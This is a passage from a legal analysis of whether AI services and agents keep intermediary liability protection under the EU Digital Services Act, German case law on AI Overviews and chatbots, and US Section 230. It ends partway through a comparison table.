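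The best reply to the critics is that if automation preserved neutrality, any platform could avoid being treated as having control by turning its instructions to staff into code. A company that picked ten posts a day by hand for its front page would risk losing the exemption for them, while one that wrote software to pick ten billion would keep it, despite having far more influence over what people saw. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), a London law firm's commentary, adds that the exemption exists for providers that merely store what users supply, and that this reason "falls away" once the provider controls how the information spreads. The harm from a false accusation often depends much more on how many people see it than on its being stored on a server.

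This seems right as far as it goes, and it also answers the point that every host has some control. The Court relied on choices that a provider has actually made about what to show, not on the power to delete content, which even the most passive host has. De Bandt therefore reads the judgment as allowing a platform to use some ranking and recommendation systems and stay neutral, depending on whether the algorithm determines dissemination in the provider's own interest and goes beyond indexing.

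However, the reply does not resolve every problem with the Court's wording. Search results have to appear in some order, so if order of priority is a sign of control, it is unclear how a search function could be "mere" indexing. Moderation raises a similar problem. Using software to look for illegal uploads does not make a platform's role active, as the Court repeated in July, but a filter that hides dull or repetitive posts does determine, in the interest of the service, what people will not see.

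Neither side has settled whether a platform that plays an active role loses protection only for the content involved or for its whole service. Under the eBay judgment, a marketplace loses protection only for the offers it has helped with. In Pinsent Masons' *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms*, the lawyer Wesley Horion seems to read Coyote the same way, since he expects the same unlawful post to have different consequences depending on whether the platform merely hosts it or promotes it by algorithm. But the conclusion in paragraph 112 is that the *service* is not hosting. If a social network's algorithm orders everything in the feed, applying that conclusion to the whole service would leave very little of the network protected.

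The July judgment offers some support to both camps. The judges repeated the whole algorithm test in a case about YouTube, so they evidently do not think it applies only to navigation apps. Yet they decided the case on the partner review, which would have been unnecessary if YouTube's recommendation system had already cost Google the exemption. (The Italian court had asked only about the partnership, so they may simply have been answering the question.)

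### Do the rulings apply under the Digital Services Act?

Both judgments interpret Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive. Article 6 of the DSA has since replaced it, with essentially the same conditions. Under Recital 18 of the DSA, a provider does not qualify for the exemption if its active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over" the information. Church reads the "or" to mean that either is enough, as in Coyote. Even EFF thinks the Court would probably have decided the case the same way under the new law.

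One argument for a different result comes from Recital 22. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) notes that, under this recital, automatic indexing, search and personalised recommendations are not enough by themselves to establish specific knowledge of illegal content. This helps a platform answer a claim that it had knowledge, but not a claim that it had control, because the recital does not mention control and the Court treats the two as independent.

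The structure of the DSA provides a better argument. The Act regulates recommendation algorithms in detail and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. EFF infers that lawmakers regarded such platforms as hosts with extra duties. It would be odd to write detailed rules for hosts that recommend content if recommending content meant that they were not hosts. Church thinks these duties could persuade the Court to take a different approach when it hears a case under the DSA. Recital 18 also omits the word "passive" from its description of neutrality and keeps "technical and automatic", which makes it slightly easier for platforms to argue that they are neutral.

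Under Article 7 of the DSA, providers do not lose the exemption solely because they voluntarily look for illegal content in good faith. This probably would not have protected Google in the AGCOM case, because Google reviewed partners to decide who could share in advertising revenue.

The knowledge ruling in AGCOM seems likely to carry over to the DSA unchanged, since nothing in the DSA conflicts with it. The algorithm test in Coyote probably carries over too, but a later court has better reasons to narrow that test than the AGCOM ruling, perhaps by returning to Szpunar's distinction between recommending users' content and turning it into something new. Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, says only that the ruling may influence how the old exemption and the new duties fit together. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État or the Consiglio di Stato has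 given its final decision.

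## Does the Digital Services Act treat an AI service as an intermediary?

In the European cases, the drivers, sellers and video creators had all supplied something of their own, and the judges asked what the company did with it. With an AI service, a court must first decide whether the service is an intermediary at all, because the DSA's safe harbours protect only intermediary services. Article 2 leaves every other service outside the Act, even one that reaches its customers through an intermediary.

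The European Commission partly answered this question in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA. That decision determines some of OpenAI's duties. Other articles determine whether OpenAI or any other operator is exempt from liability for what its system writes or does, and legislators wrote those articles for companies that carry or store other people's information.

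### What counts as an intermediary service

Article 3(g) of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, defines three intermediary services: conduits, caches and hosts. A host stores information "provided by, and at the request of," a recipient of the service. A service therefore hosts information only if the user both provided it and asked for it to be stored.

The Digital Services Act defines a recipient as any natural or legal person who uses the service. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot be the recipient who provided the text of a listing. Either the shopkeeper with the 200 bottles of perfume provided the text, or no recipient did.

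Under recital 15, the Act's rules apply only to those of a company's services that fall within its scope. A court can therefore treat the storage of uploaded files differently from a purchase by an agent, without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is an intermediary. However, under recital 6, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, the Act should not affect the rules on a service that is not an intermediary, even where an intermediary service is an integral part of it. An operator that stores a user's files and passwords only so that its agent can run errands may, on the whole, be providing an errand service rather than an intermediary service.

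Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". Yet search engines are missing from the Act's list of three intermediary services (conduits, caches and hosts). Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) report in *Between search and platform* that the Council wanted to list search engines separately and give them the same liability protection as caches, but this proposal failed. Under recital 28, a search engine can use the liability exemptions only to the extent that it qualifies as one of the three listed services.

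### What an AI service stores for its users

An AI service is easiest to treat as an intermediary for the material that users put into it. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a host for two kinds of this material, custom GPTs and prompts.

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with her own instructions and files. She expects these to stay until she deletes them, as she would with a web host. Any registered user can find and open a public custom GPT. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this part of ChatGPT is also an online platform, the DSA's term for a host that spreads its users' information to the public at their request.

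Users only implicitly request that their prompts be stored. They expect to return to old conversations, and a chat cannot continue coherently without its earlier messages. An implied request seems right for the chat history, but it is less convincing for prompts that OpenAI keeps to develop later models, because OpenAI stores those for its own purposes.

Suppose a user uploads a pirated medical textbook to a public custom GPT. OpenAI's position on that file would resemble Cyando's position on the textbooks in its file-sharing service, and it could claim protection as a neutral host until it learned of the file and failed to remove it. But if the custom GPT then answers a student's question about kidney disease, the answer is a new text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs do not meet the hosting criteria. (An answer that repeats three pages of the book word for word is the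 most favourable case for OpenAI, since a user did supply those words.)

The same distinction applies to a hosted agent. The shopkeeper's instructions, stock list and photographs of the bottles are information she provided. If one of the photographs belongs to somebody else, the operator can plausibly claim the hosting exemption for the copy on its servers. The exemption is harder to claim for what the agent writes and sends.

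### Can an agent's operator be a mere conduit?

Agents send emails, fill in forms and place orders over a network. Article 4 protects a company from liability for information it transmits only if the company does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information.

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent decides to try wholesalers. It finds six online and emails each one. In one email, it falsely claims that a rival dealer's perfume is fake, and the rival sues the operator.

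The operator can reasonably argue that the shopkeeper initiated the email when she typed the goal, even though the software sent it later. This argument works well if she asked for emails to wholesalers, less well if she asked only for the best price, and hardly at all for a business agent that starts by itself when a database changes.

Whether the operator selects the receiver depends on the task. A user who supplies an address selects the receiver herself. Here she supplied none, and the operator's system picked six companies that she may never have heard of.

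The last condition is the biggest obstacle, because the agent composed the false sentence. Compressing a photograph would presumably count as technical handling, but writing the message would not. An agent could meet all three conditions if a user told it to send a particular text to a particular address at once, but such tasks are a small part of what people want agents for.

The shopkeeper's email provider is in a much better position. Recital 28 mentions web-based email among the services that can qualify, and the provider neither wrote nor addressed the message. Article 4 can therefore cover the email provider but not the agent's operator for the same false sentence.

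The caching exemption in Article 5 is of little help to an agent's operator. It covers copies made solely to make onward transmission to other recipients more efficient or secure. An agent often copies a web page to the operator's server, but it does so in order to use the page.

### Is the agent's listing hosted information?

Article 6(1) contains the hosting exemption, whose best-known condition is that the operator has no actual knowledge of illegal content. The operator easily meets this condition for the perfume listing until someone complains, because nobody there read the listing.

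However, that condition matters only for information that a recipient provided and asked the company to store. Here the shopkeeper provided a goal, and the model generated the luxury brand name and the sentence around it. "Storage" also describes this poorly, because the copy that the trade mark owner objects to is on the marketplace's servers. The marketplace can claim to host it, as it would any listing from a seller's account. The operator would be claiming an exemption for storage when the complaint is that its system published something elsewhere.

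Article 6(2) removes the exemption where the recipient acts under the authority or control of the provider. An operator would therefore struggle to claim the exemption by arguing that its agent stands in for the user and that a court should treat the agent's words as a recipient's information. The operator configures the agent and runs it on its own servers, so even if the agent were a recipient, it would clearly be under the operator's control.

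The reply is stronger if the words are treated as the shopkeeper's own, because the agent was working for her. The question under Article 6(2) is then whether the operator controls her, and normally it does not, since she can change or stop the agent's task. But the legislators' own example of control is a marketplace that sets the price of a trader's goods, and an agent told to get the best price also sets the price. The two cases probably differ, because the shopkeeper delegated that decision and can take it back, while a trader on such a marketplace cannot. They differ less if the agent closes sales without asking her, and they are quite close if the marketplace itself supplies the agent and takes a commission.

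Article 6(3) is a narrower exception for consumer protection law, covering platforms on which consumers conclude contracts with traders. Such a platform cannot use the hosting exemption if an average consumer would believe that the information or product came from the platform itself or from a trader under its control. Recital 24 gives examples, such as withholding the trader's identity until after the sale or marketing the product in the platform's own name.

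Appearance alone is enough for the exception to apply, even if the platform had no control. A shopping assistant could easily create that appearance. If a customer asks for a kettle, sees one recommendation in the assistant's voice and pays inside the chat, she may well think she bought it from the assistant's operator. But the exception only removes the hosting exemption from online platforms, and an operator that is not a host never had that exemption.

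### Information from the provider itself

Recital 18 excludes the provider's own information from the exemptions, "including" information "developed under the editorial responsibility of that provider". The word "including" implies that editorial responsibility is only one case, so the perfume listing could still be the provider's own information even though no editor saw it.

The operator's best argument comes from the same recital, which describes a neutral service as "merely technical and automatic processing" of what the recipient provided. A model does process the user's prompt automatically. If the shopkeeper writes a listing in Polish and the agent translates it faithfully into German, it seems fair to call the German text her information. The case is even clearer if the agent only corrects her spelling.

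The argument weakens as the output contains more that she did not provide. She never mentioned a luxury brand, so the brand cannot be a processed form of anything she provided. Automation alone does not support the argument either, because the Court of Justice held in Coyote System that a company can exercise control through its algorithm. The text of the DSA gives no clear answer for the many ordinary tasks between the translation and the invented brand, such as turning rough notes into an advertisement. German courts have already had to decide when an AI system's answer is the provider's own statement.

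### The designation of ChatGPT

The DSA places extra duties on search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the only other services in that category were Google Search, with 364 million declared users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

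The 159.1 million figure comes from OpenAI, and the Commission published it without endorsing the counting method. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that its published EU figures include only the use of ChatGPT for search.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it is an AI system that responds to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web. In Agence Europe's earlier *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct users to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X.

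OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and take measures to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' health. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits, publish a register of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. These duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI of the decision. The Commission puts the deadline at January 2027, while PPC Land puts it at the end of December 2026. The general duties for search engines already applied to ChatGPT.

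Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that OpenAI's new duties include assessing risks before it releases a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This could matter for agents, because a tool that lets ChatGPT spend its users' money might well be such a function, provided it belongs to the service the Commission designated.

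It is unclear whether the Digital Services Act treats an AI service as an intermediary. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, digital policy consultants Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 includes in the risk assessment. In early September, they left open whether the Commission would ever designate the chat function in its own right.

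The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) also describes a hybrid service, but it names both parts, private messaging and an online platform, and attaches the designation to the public Channels feature. The ChatGPT press release identifies the search engine but does not name the other part of the hybrid.

### Why the duties do not bring a shield

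Under recital 41 of the DSA, the duties are independent of liability, and the two "need therefore to be assessed separately". PPC Land reports, for example, that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its service. The Commission did not need to establish that Temu was liable to the buyer of any particular product. A platform with a flawless risk assessment can still lose the hosting exemption for a listing it has promoted.

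OpenAI can argue that the designation helps it. A search engine is by definition an intermediary service, so the Commission must have regarded ChatGPT as an intermediary in at least some respect. That does not establish that ChatGPT is an intermediary for its outputs. Storing users' queries may be enough to make OpenAI a host of those queries, but someone whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a convicted fraudster is complaining about an output.

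The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that designating ChatGPT as a very large online platform instead would have shielded OpenAI from liability. This is partly right, because the Act classes every online platform as a host, which can qualify for a liability exemption, and has no equivalent rule for search engines. But the exemption would have covered only what users provided, such as the instructions in a public custom GPT, and not text that ChatGPT wrote itself.

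### How scholars classify AI services

The designation follows an argument first made soon after ChatGPT appeared. Botero Arcila (2023), in *Is it a Platform?*, argued that the DSA's definition of a search engine could already cover some large language models, because the definition does not depend on the format of the results. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, she thought search engines did not fit squarely into any of the intermediary categories but could come under a broad reading of hosting, since ChatGPT stores users' queries much as AdWords stored information for advertisers. The comparison is limited because Google stored the advertisements Louis Vuitton objected to, whereas people who object to a chatbot's answer rarely object to the stored query.

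Vermeulen and Lemoine classified ChatGPT as a search engine in 2023 because it was about to gain web access and would then be able to search "in principle, all websites". Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi, in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), argued more broadly that a service should be classified by the function it performs for its users, and that excluding ChatGPT because it writes answers instead of listing links would put form over function.

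Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, supports the classification for a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer. Lorente and Gardhouse would also include answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, arguing that training gives a model something comparable to a search index. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(j), which requires searches of websites, and with the recital, which assumes them. They cite a figure that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries, so their reading would extend the classification to the other 54%.

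They see agents as the next stage of the same development, in which people stop visiting websites and software finds the information and performs the task. Their description fits the first of these steps, since the shopkeeper's agent does something very like a search when it compares perfume prices on 40 websites. The definition of a search engine does not apply when the agent posts the listing, because it is no longer returning results to anyone.

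They classify the service as a hybrid of search engine and online platform, and regard both as forms of hosting. They base this on prompts and custom GPTs, having conceded the point about outputs to Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a generative model falls outside the hosting definition because the model, rather than the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also relied on the eBay judgment, reasoning that if promoting a seller's offer can end a marketplace's neutrality, generating the content is an even greater interference.

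In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo attribute to Edwards and colleagues a similar objection that the prompt is the only information the user of a generative system provides. They add that if generating an answer counts as creating content, the operator is a content provider, and the special liability rules were never meant for content providers. In a student thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), Ershad Tavanadoost concludes that none of the existing categories is adequate and proposes a new one.

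A court could accept both positions, because the argument for calling ChatGPT a search engine is mostly about giving OpenAI duties, while the argument against calling it an intermediary is mostly about liability for what it generates. Lorente and Gardhouse agree with the critics on whether outputs are hosted information. That question also matters for agents, since a listing an agent posts or an email it sends is an output.

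Bassini and Palumbo nevertheless want the DSA to apply to generative AI. They point out that the Commission can investigate Grok as part of X, and argue that it would be paradoxical if it could not investigate the same chatbot operating on its own. They would offer operators a liability shield in return for accepting the DSA's duties. They recommend this as a pragmatic solution, and acknowledge that it is disputable whether AI output is third-party content.

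## Is text generated by an AI system the provider's own statement?

Even scholars who favour classifying ChatGPT as an intermediary concede that its answers are not hosted information. Companies and associations have sued over such answers in Germany, and the courts have had to decide whose statements they are. The hosting exemption does not cover an answer that is the provider's own statement, because recital 18 of the DSA excludes a provider's own information.

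### Adoption of content

Under the long-standing German doctrine of adoption of content (*Zu-eigen-Machen*), a provider answers for third-party content as its author once it has visibly taken responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, judges this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user who considers all the circumstances, and it has told lower courts to be cautious about finding adoption. The doctrine overlaps with the "intellectual control" that Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe described in the YouTube case.

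What a claimant has to prove depends on whether the provider has adopted the content as its own. Under German law, someone whose reputation has suffered can demand an injunction against an "interferer" (*Störer*), whether or not the interferer was at fault. A direct interferer caused the harm through its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributed to someone else's conduct. A search engine that only links to a defamatory page is an indirect interferer and has to act only after a specific notice of an obvious violation. If it adopts the content, it becomes a direct interferer.

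The Hamburg Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) applied the doctrine to the chatbot Grok in an injunction of 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025). In August, Grok's X account had replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any state money. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact obtained the injunction against xAI, which develops Grok.

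In two sentences, the court found that the account's operator had to answer for the AI's statements and had "at any rate" adopted them by presenting them on its account. By saying "at any rate", the court avoided a difficulty. Adoption normally assumes that somebody else wrote the content, and it is hard to say who that would be here. The order is also weak evidence of how a contested case would end, because the judges held no oral hearing, xAI submitted nothing, and it is unclear whether the order is final.

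### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

Google contested the issue in LG München I (2026), a judgment of the Munich Regional Court I of 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete function suggested a search for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google places above its search results. The overview began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, then described subscription traps and advised readers what to do. The system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

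The judges treated the overview as Google's own content and Google as a direct interferer. They gave three main reasons:

- **Own words and structure.** The overview answered the query with "Yes", and then arranged the material under headings of its own, such as the typical features of the scam and what readers should do. None of the linked pages was organised in this way. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with influence over its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own.
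- **Claims found in no source.** No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of frequently changing their names. The judges gave this reason the most weight.
- **Nobody else to sue.** The publishers could not sue the authors of the linked pages, who had never made these claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would have no adequate remedy.

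The first reason applies far more widely than the second, because almost every chatbot answer, even an accurate summary, has its own wording and structure, while only some answers contain claims that their sources do not. The third reason is about consequences and does not show who made a statement. It is also much weaker if the overview accurately repeats a defamatory article, because the victim can then sue the article's author.

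The judges rejected the hosting exemption in one sentence, saying that Google was not acting only as a host. They did not examine whether Google was neutral, or whether it had knowledge or control of information from users. Under Article 6(4) of the DSA, the exemption would not have protected Google from an injunction anyway. The outcome depended in practice on Google's status as a direct interferer under German law.

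PPC Land reports that two of the publishers' claims still failed. One concerned a statement that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. The statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other concerned an allegation that appeared in neither overview, although readers might have inferred it.

The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express any person's conviction. Google thus had to answer for the text as its own statement, but received less protection than a human speaker would have. This is easier to justify because the court regarded AI search mainly as a commercial service and the opinions rested on false facts.

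The injunction is preliminary. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on 12 June that the judgment was not final and that Google intended to appeal. Google had one month to do so, according to the law firm TCI Law's commentary *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. It is unclear whether Google appealed.

### Why two older rulings did not protect Google

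Google relied on two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court held that a search engine does not have to check the pages it finds. The search engine has no relationship with the pages' authors and usually cannot investigate their claims, and a general duty to check would threaten a service without which people could hardly use the internet.

LG München I accepted this reasoning for links but not for overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. People can also find their way around the internet using the ordinary links alone.

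The other judgment, from 2013, concerned Google's autocomplete and is closer to the active-role test. The Federal Court of Justice held that suggesting search terms was not merely technical, automatic and passive, because Google processed users' queries in its own program and formed combinations of words from them. Google was therefore responsible for the suggestions in principle. But the court limited its liability to cases where it had learned of a possible violation and failed to act. So a court can find that a company was not merely passive and still hold it liable only after a notice.

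The Munich judges distinguished AI overviews from autocomplete because autocomplete suggests a query, while an overview formulates an answer. They did not decide whether an operator must check an overview only after receiving a notice, because the publishers had notified Google. However, they refused to limit the duty to check to obvious violations.

TCI Law concludes that an AI which Google itself deploys is not a third party, so the notice procedure should not apply, a result it at first finds surprising. Its main worry is that the safest response would be to stop the AI from making any negative statements about companies or people. Someone who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt would then get no useful answer. That is a good reason to be careful about the remedy, but the false statements about the publishers are still Google's own.

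### The Berlin judgment on "scent twins"

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Google in LG Berlin II (2026). The claimant belonged to a perfume group that sells through selected dealers. When users asked for "scent twins" of one of its perfumes, AI Overviews and a second feature, AI Mode, named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. Advertisements for the imitations sometimes appeared above the text.

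The company argued, among other things, that Google played an active role because it had developed and trained the AI, decided which pages to index, structured the answers and placed them above the ordinary results. The company expressly did not base its case on a failure to act after a notice. The court did not rule on the hosting exemption and considered only whether Google itself had used the trade marks.

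The Court of Justice treats a company as using a trade mark only if the company has some control over the use and the use is part of its own commercial communication. In a 2022 case about Louboutin shoes, it held that an online marketplace may be using a mark if a reasonably observant user could think that the marketplace itself sells the goods. The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that anyone would make this connection between Google's search service and the perfumes. Income from advertisers did not change the result, just as it had not in the Google keyword case.

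The judges could have stopped there, but they also held that Google neither presented the texts as its own nor adopted them. In their view, users understand that an overview is just a new format for search results, in which an AI summarises other people's pages. The links and preview images help show this, but the judges thought it would be clear even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources.

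The company also lost its claim under unfair competition law because it sells perfume and Google runs a search engine, so the two are not competitors. It is unclear whether the company appealed.

### Can both courts be right?

The Munich and Berlin results are compatible because the courts applied different laws. In Munich the question was who had made a false statement, and in Berlin it was whether Google had used a trade mark in its own commercial communication. A magazine that compares two perfumes writes its own article but does not sell either perfume. Google could likewise be the author of the scent-twin texts without using the marks.

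The facts also differed. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's note *KI Flash* (2026), the Berlin texts largely kept to the content of the ordinary search results, while the Munich overview contained invented connections and advice. *KI Flash* concludes that a provider is more likely to be held responsible for an output as its own the more evaluative it is and the further it goes beyond its sources. That is a useful guide, but it describes a matter of degree, whereas the courts used categories. The Munich court did not say that a faithful summary would have been someone else's statement, and the Berlin court did not say what would follow if a summary contained an error.

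The two courts' views of the average user are harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges thought users would see the overview as a summary of other people's pages. Google had argued much the same in Munich, adding that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Munich judges replied that the overview was complete in itself, gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. They drew on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it.

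TCI Law therefore suggests a prominent disclaimer at the top of each overview, and doubts that the current small grey note at the end is enough. A better disclaimer might change how users understand the text, but the claims about the publishers still appeared in none of the sources.

### Who influences the output?

The two courts disagree most clearly about control. According to LG München I, only Google has influence over the AI and its algorithms. According to LG Berlin II, Google has no "determining influence" on the content, which depends only on what third-party information matches the query under patterns the AI has recognised.

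Google sets the rules by which the system writes, but nobody at Google decides which perfume a particular overview names. The Berlin judges seem to have been looking for influence over particular results, since they noted that nothing suggested Google favoured its advertisers. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that Google shapes what users read by choosing the model, setting its parameters and deciding how answers are structured. Bridgeman (2026), in *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?*, makes a similar point about ranking sources and judging their reliability, but leaves open whether this is legally relevant control.

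The Berlin court also had to distinguish a 2018 trade mark judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice treated a website's search results as the operator's own choice, even though software selected them by analysing customers' behaviour. It is not obvious why an automated selection of web pages should be treated differently.

Two other German courts lean towards the Munich court's view. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes a September 2025 ruling by the Frankfurt Regional Court on an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. Surgeons sued Google under the ban on abusing a dominant market position, arguing that one sentence falsely implied that the operation cuts through the organ itself. The judges dismissed the application because the next lines explained that surgeons loosen only the ligaments, so the overview was "ultimately not false". But they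 had "doubts about this lack of influence" that Google claimed, and thought an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses.

The Frankfurt court also classified overviews as search results under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms. This classification leaves open whether Google is responsible for the text of the overviews under other laws.

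The Hamm Higher Regional Court went further on 12 May 2026, in a case about a beauty clinic's website chatbot. When asked whether the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot wrongly said they were. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct. The clinic had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such error. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool, not a third party, and that the clinic had shown its control by having the chatbot reprogrammed after the complaint. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed.

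The Munich view also fits better with the Court of Justice's judgment on algorithmic control in Coyote System. That judgment concerned hosting, and control over the use of a trade mark is a separate legal concept. Still, it would be odd to hold that a company controls the order in which its algorithm displays other people's reports but not the text its own model generates.

### From statements to acts

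All of these cases concern statements. Google's users typed a search or a question and received text, and they did not ask the system to do anything else. The clinic's chatbot could also book appointments, but the dispute was only about its answers.

An agent's listing or email is also a statement, so the reasoning partly applies. The shopkeeper with 200 bottles of perfume never mentioned the luxury brand that the agent put in her listing. The Munich court's reasoning about claims found in no source suggests that the mention of the brand is the operator's statement. But the listing appears under her seller account, and a buyer may never learn that the operator exists, so a court that asks how the text looks to an average user would probably regard it as hers. Google's overviews did not raise this conflict because they appeared on Google's own page.

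Against a trade mark claim, the operator could also use the Berlin reasoning to argue that the listing advertises the shopkeeper's goods and not the operator's. The shopkeeper resembles the clinic in the Hamm case, since both have software address customers for them. But the clinic could have its chatbot reprogrammed, while she can probably do little more than change her instructions or stop the task. The Munich court's concern about leaving victims with nobody to sue is weaker here, because the trade mark owner can sue her.

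How much the shopkeeper specified could also matter. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I held OpenAI liable for infringing text that ChatGPT had produced, in a copyright case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. The court found that OpenAI controlled the infringement because the prompts were simple, but accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes the output. Förster (2026) notes that an appeal was pending in April 2026. By analogy, "sell these for the best price" would leave control with the operator, while an instruction to mention a particular luxury brand might transfer it to the shopkeeper.

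The analogy becomes much weaker when the agent pays a bill or accepts a contract. A court has no sources to compare a payment with, and the payment's wording and structure do not help identify who made it. The court would have to decide whose act the payment was.

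## Does Section 230 protect what an AI system says or does?

The German courts had to decide whether a generated text was the provider's own statement. American courts face nearly the same question under Section 230, which protects an online service only from claims over information that someone else provided.

For the shopkeeper's agent, the answer would matter most in a dispute over its email falsely telling a wholesaler that a rival dealer's perfume was fake. The rival could sue the operator for defamation, and Section 230 often blocks defamation claims against online services. The section would not block the trade mark owner's federal claims, because it leaves federal intellectual property law untouched. Whether it blocks state trade mark claims is less certain. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that a California court applied the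 section to such claims against the flower-selling platform Teleflora in September 2025. He considers this correct in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region covering California and other western states, but says that courts elsewhere have not generally accepted it.

### The elements of the defence

Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A defendant therefore has to establish three things:

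1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. This covers almost any service that lets several users reach a server, including internet access providers. Conduits have as much protection as web hosts, so US courts do not need the EU's three categories. An agent that runs on its operator's servers would probably qualify.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker. That is the case if it concerns a publisher's work, such as reviewing or editing somebody else's material, or deciding whether to publish or withdraw it.
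3. Somebody else provided the information.

The third element depends on who counts as an information content provider, defined as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The words "in part" mean that one item can have two providers. If the operator is one of them, it has no protection for that item, even if the user is the other.

Under a literal reading of the definition, a website would lose its protection if it corrected the spelling in a defamatory comment. Courts have avoided that result by requiring a *material contribution*, meaning that the service helped create what makes the content unlawful.

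### Roommates.com

The leading case is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. The website matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. Subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children, and what they preferred in a roommate. They could also write freely in a box headed "Additional Comments".

*Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the court denied protection for the compulsory questions and the resulting profiles because the website had required users to answer discriminatory questions. The court kept the protection for the comments box because its prompt was generic and did not encourage anything illegal. A subscriber who typed "no children" into the box wrote those words without the website's help, unlike one who answered the compulsory question. A company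 can therefore be protected for part of a page and not for the rest, much as eBay could be protected for some offers and not others under the European Court's offer-by-offer approach.

Roommates.com lost Section 230 protection but eventually won the case, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that fair housing law does not apply to the choice of a roommate.

A more recent case involved less direct help. EZ Lynk ran an app store for software that changes how a car performs, some of which defeated emission controls. In August 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, refused EZ Lynk Section 230 protection early in the case. The government had alleged that the company recruited the makers of this software and worked with them before launch. Goldman objects that every app store gives developers technical specifications and reviews their apps.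 The court seems to have had closer cooperation in mind, but the judgment could still matter to an operator that helps outside firms build tools for its agent.

### How Section 230 differs from the active-role test

| Question | Active-role test | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| What ends protection? | Knowledge of, or control over, the stored information | Helping to create what makes the information unlawful |
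| What if the service learns of a specific illegal item? | It must act promptly or lose protection | It keeps its protection |
| Is control without authorship enough? | Yes | No |
| Does ranking content end protection? | It may, since Coyote System | Usually not, though one appeals court disagrees |

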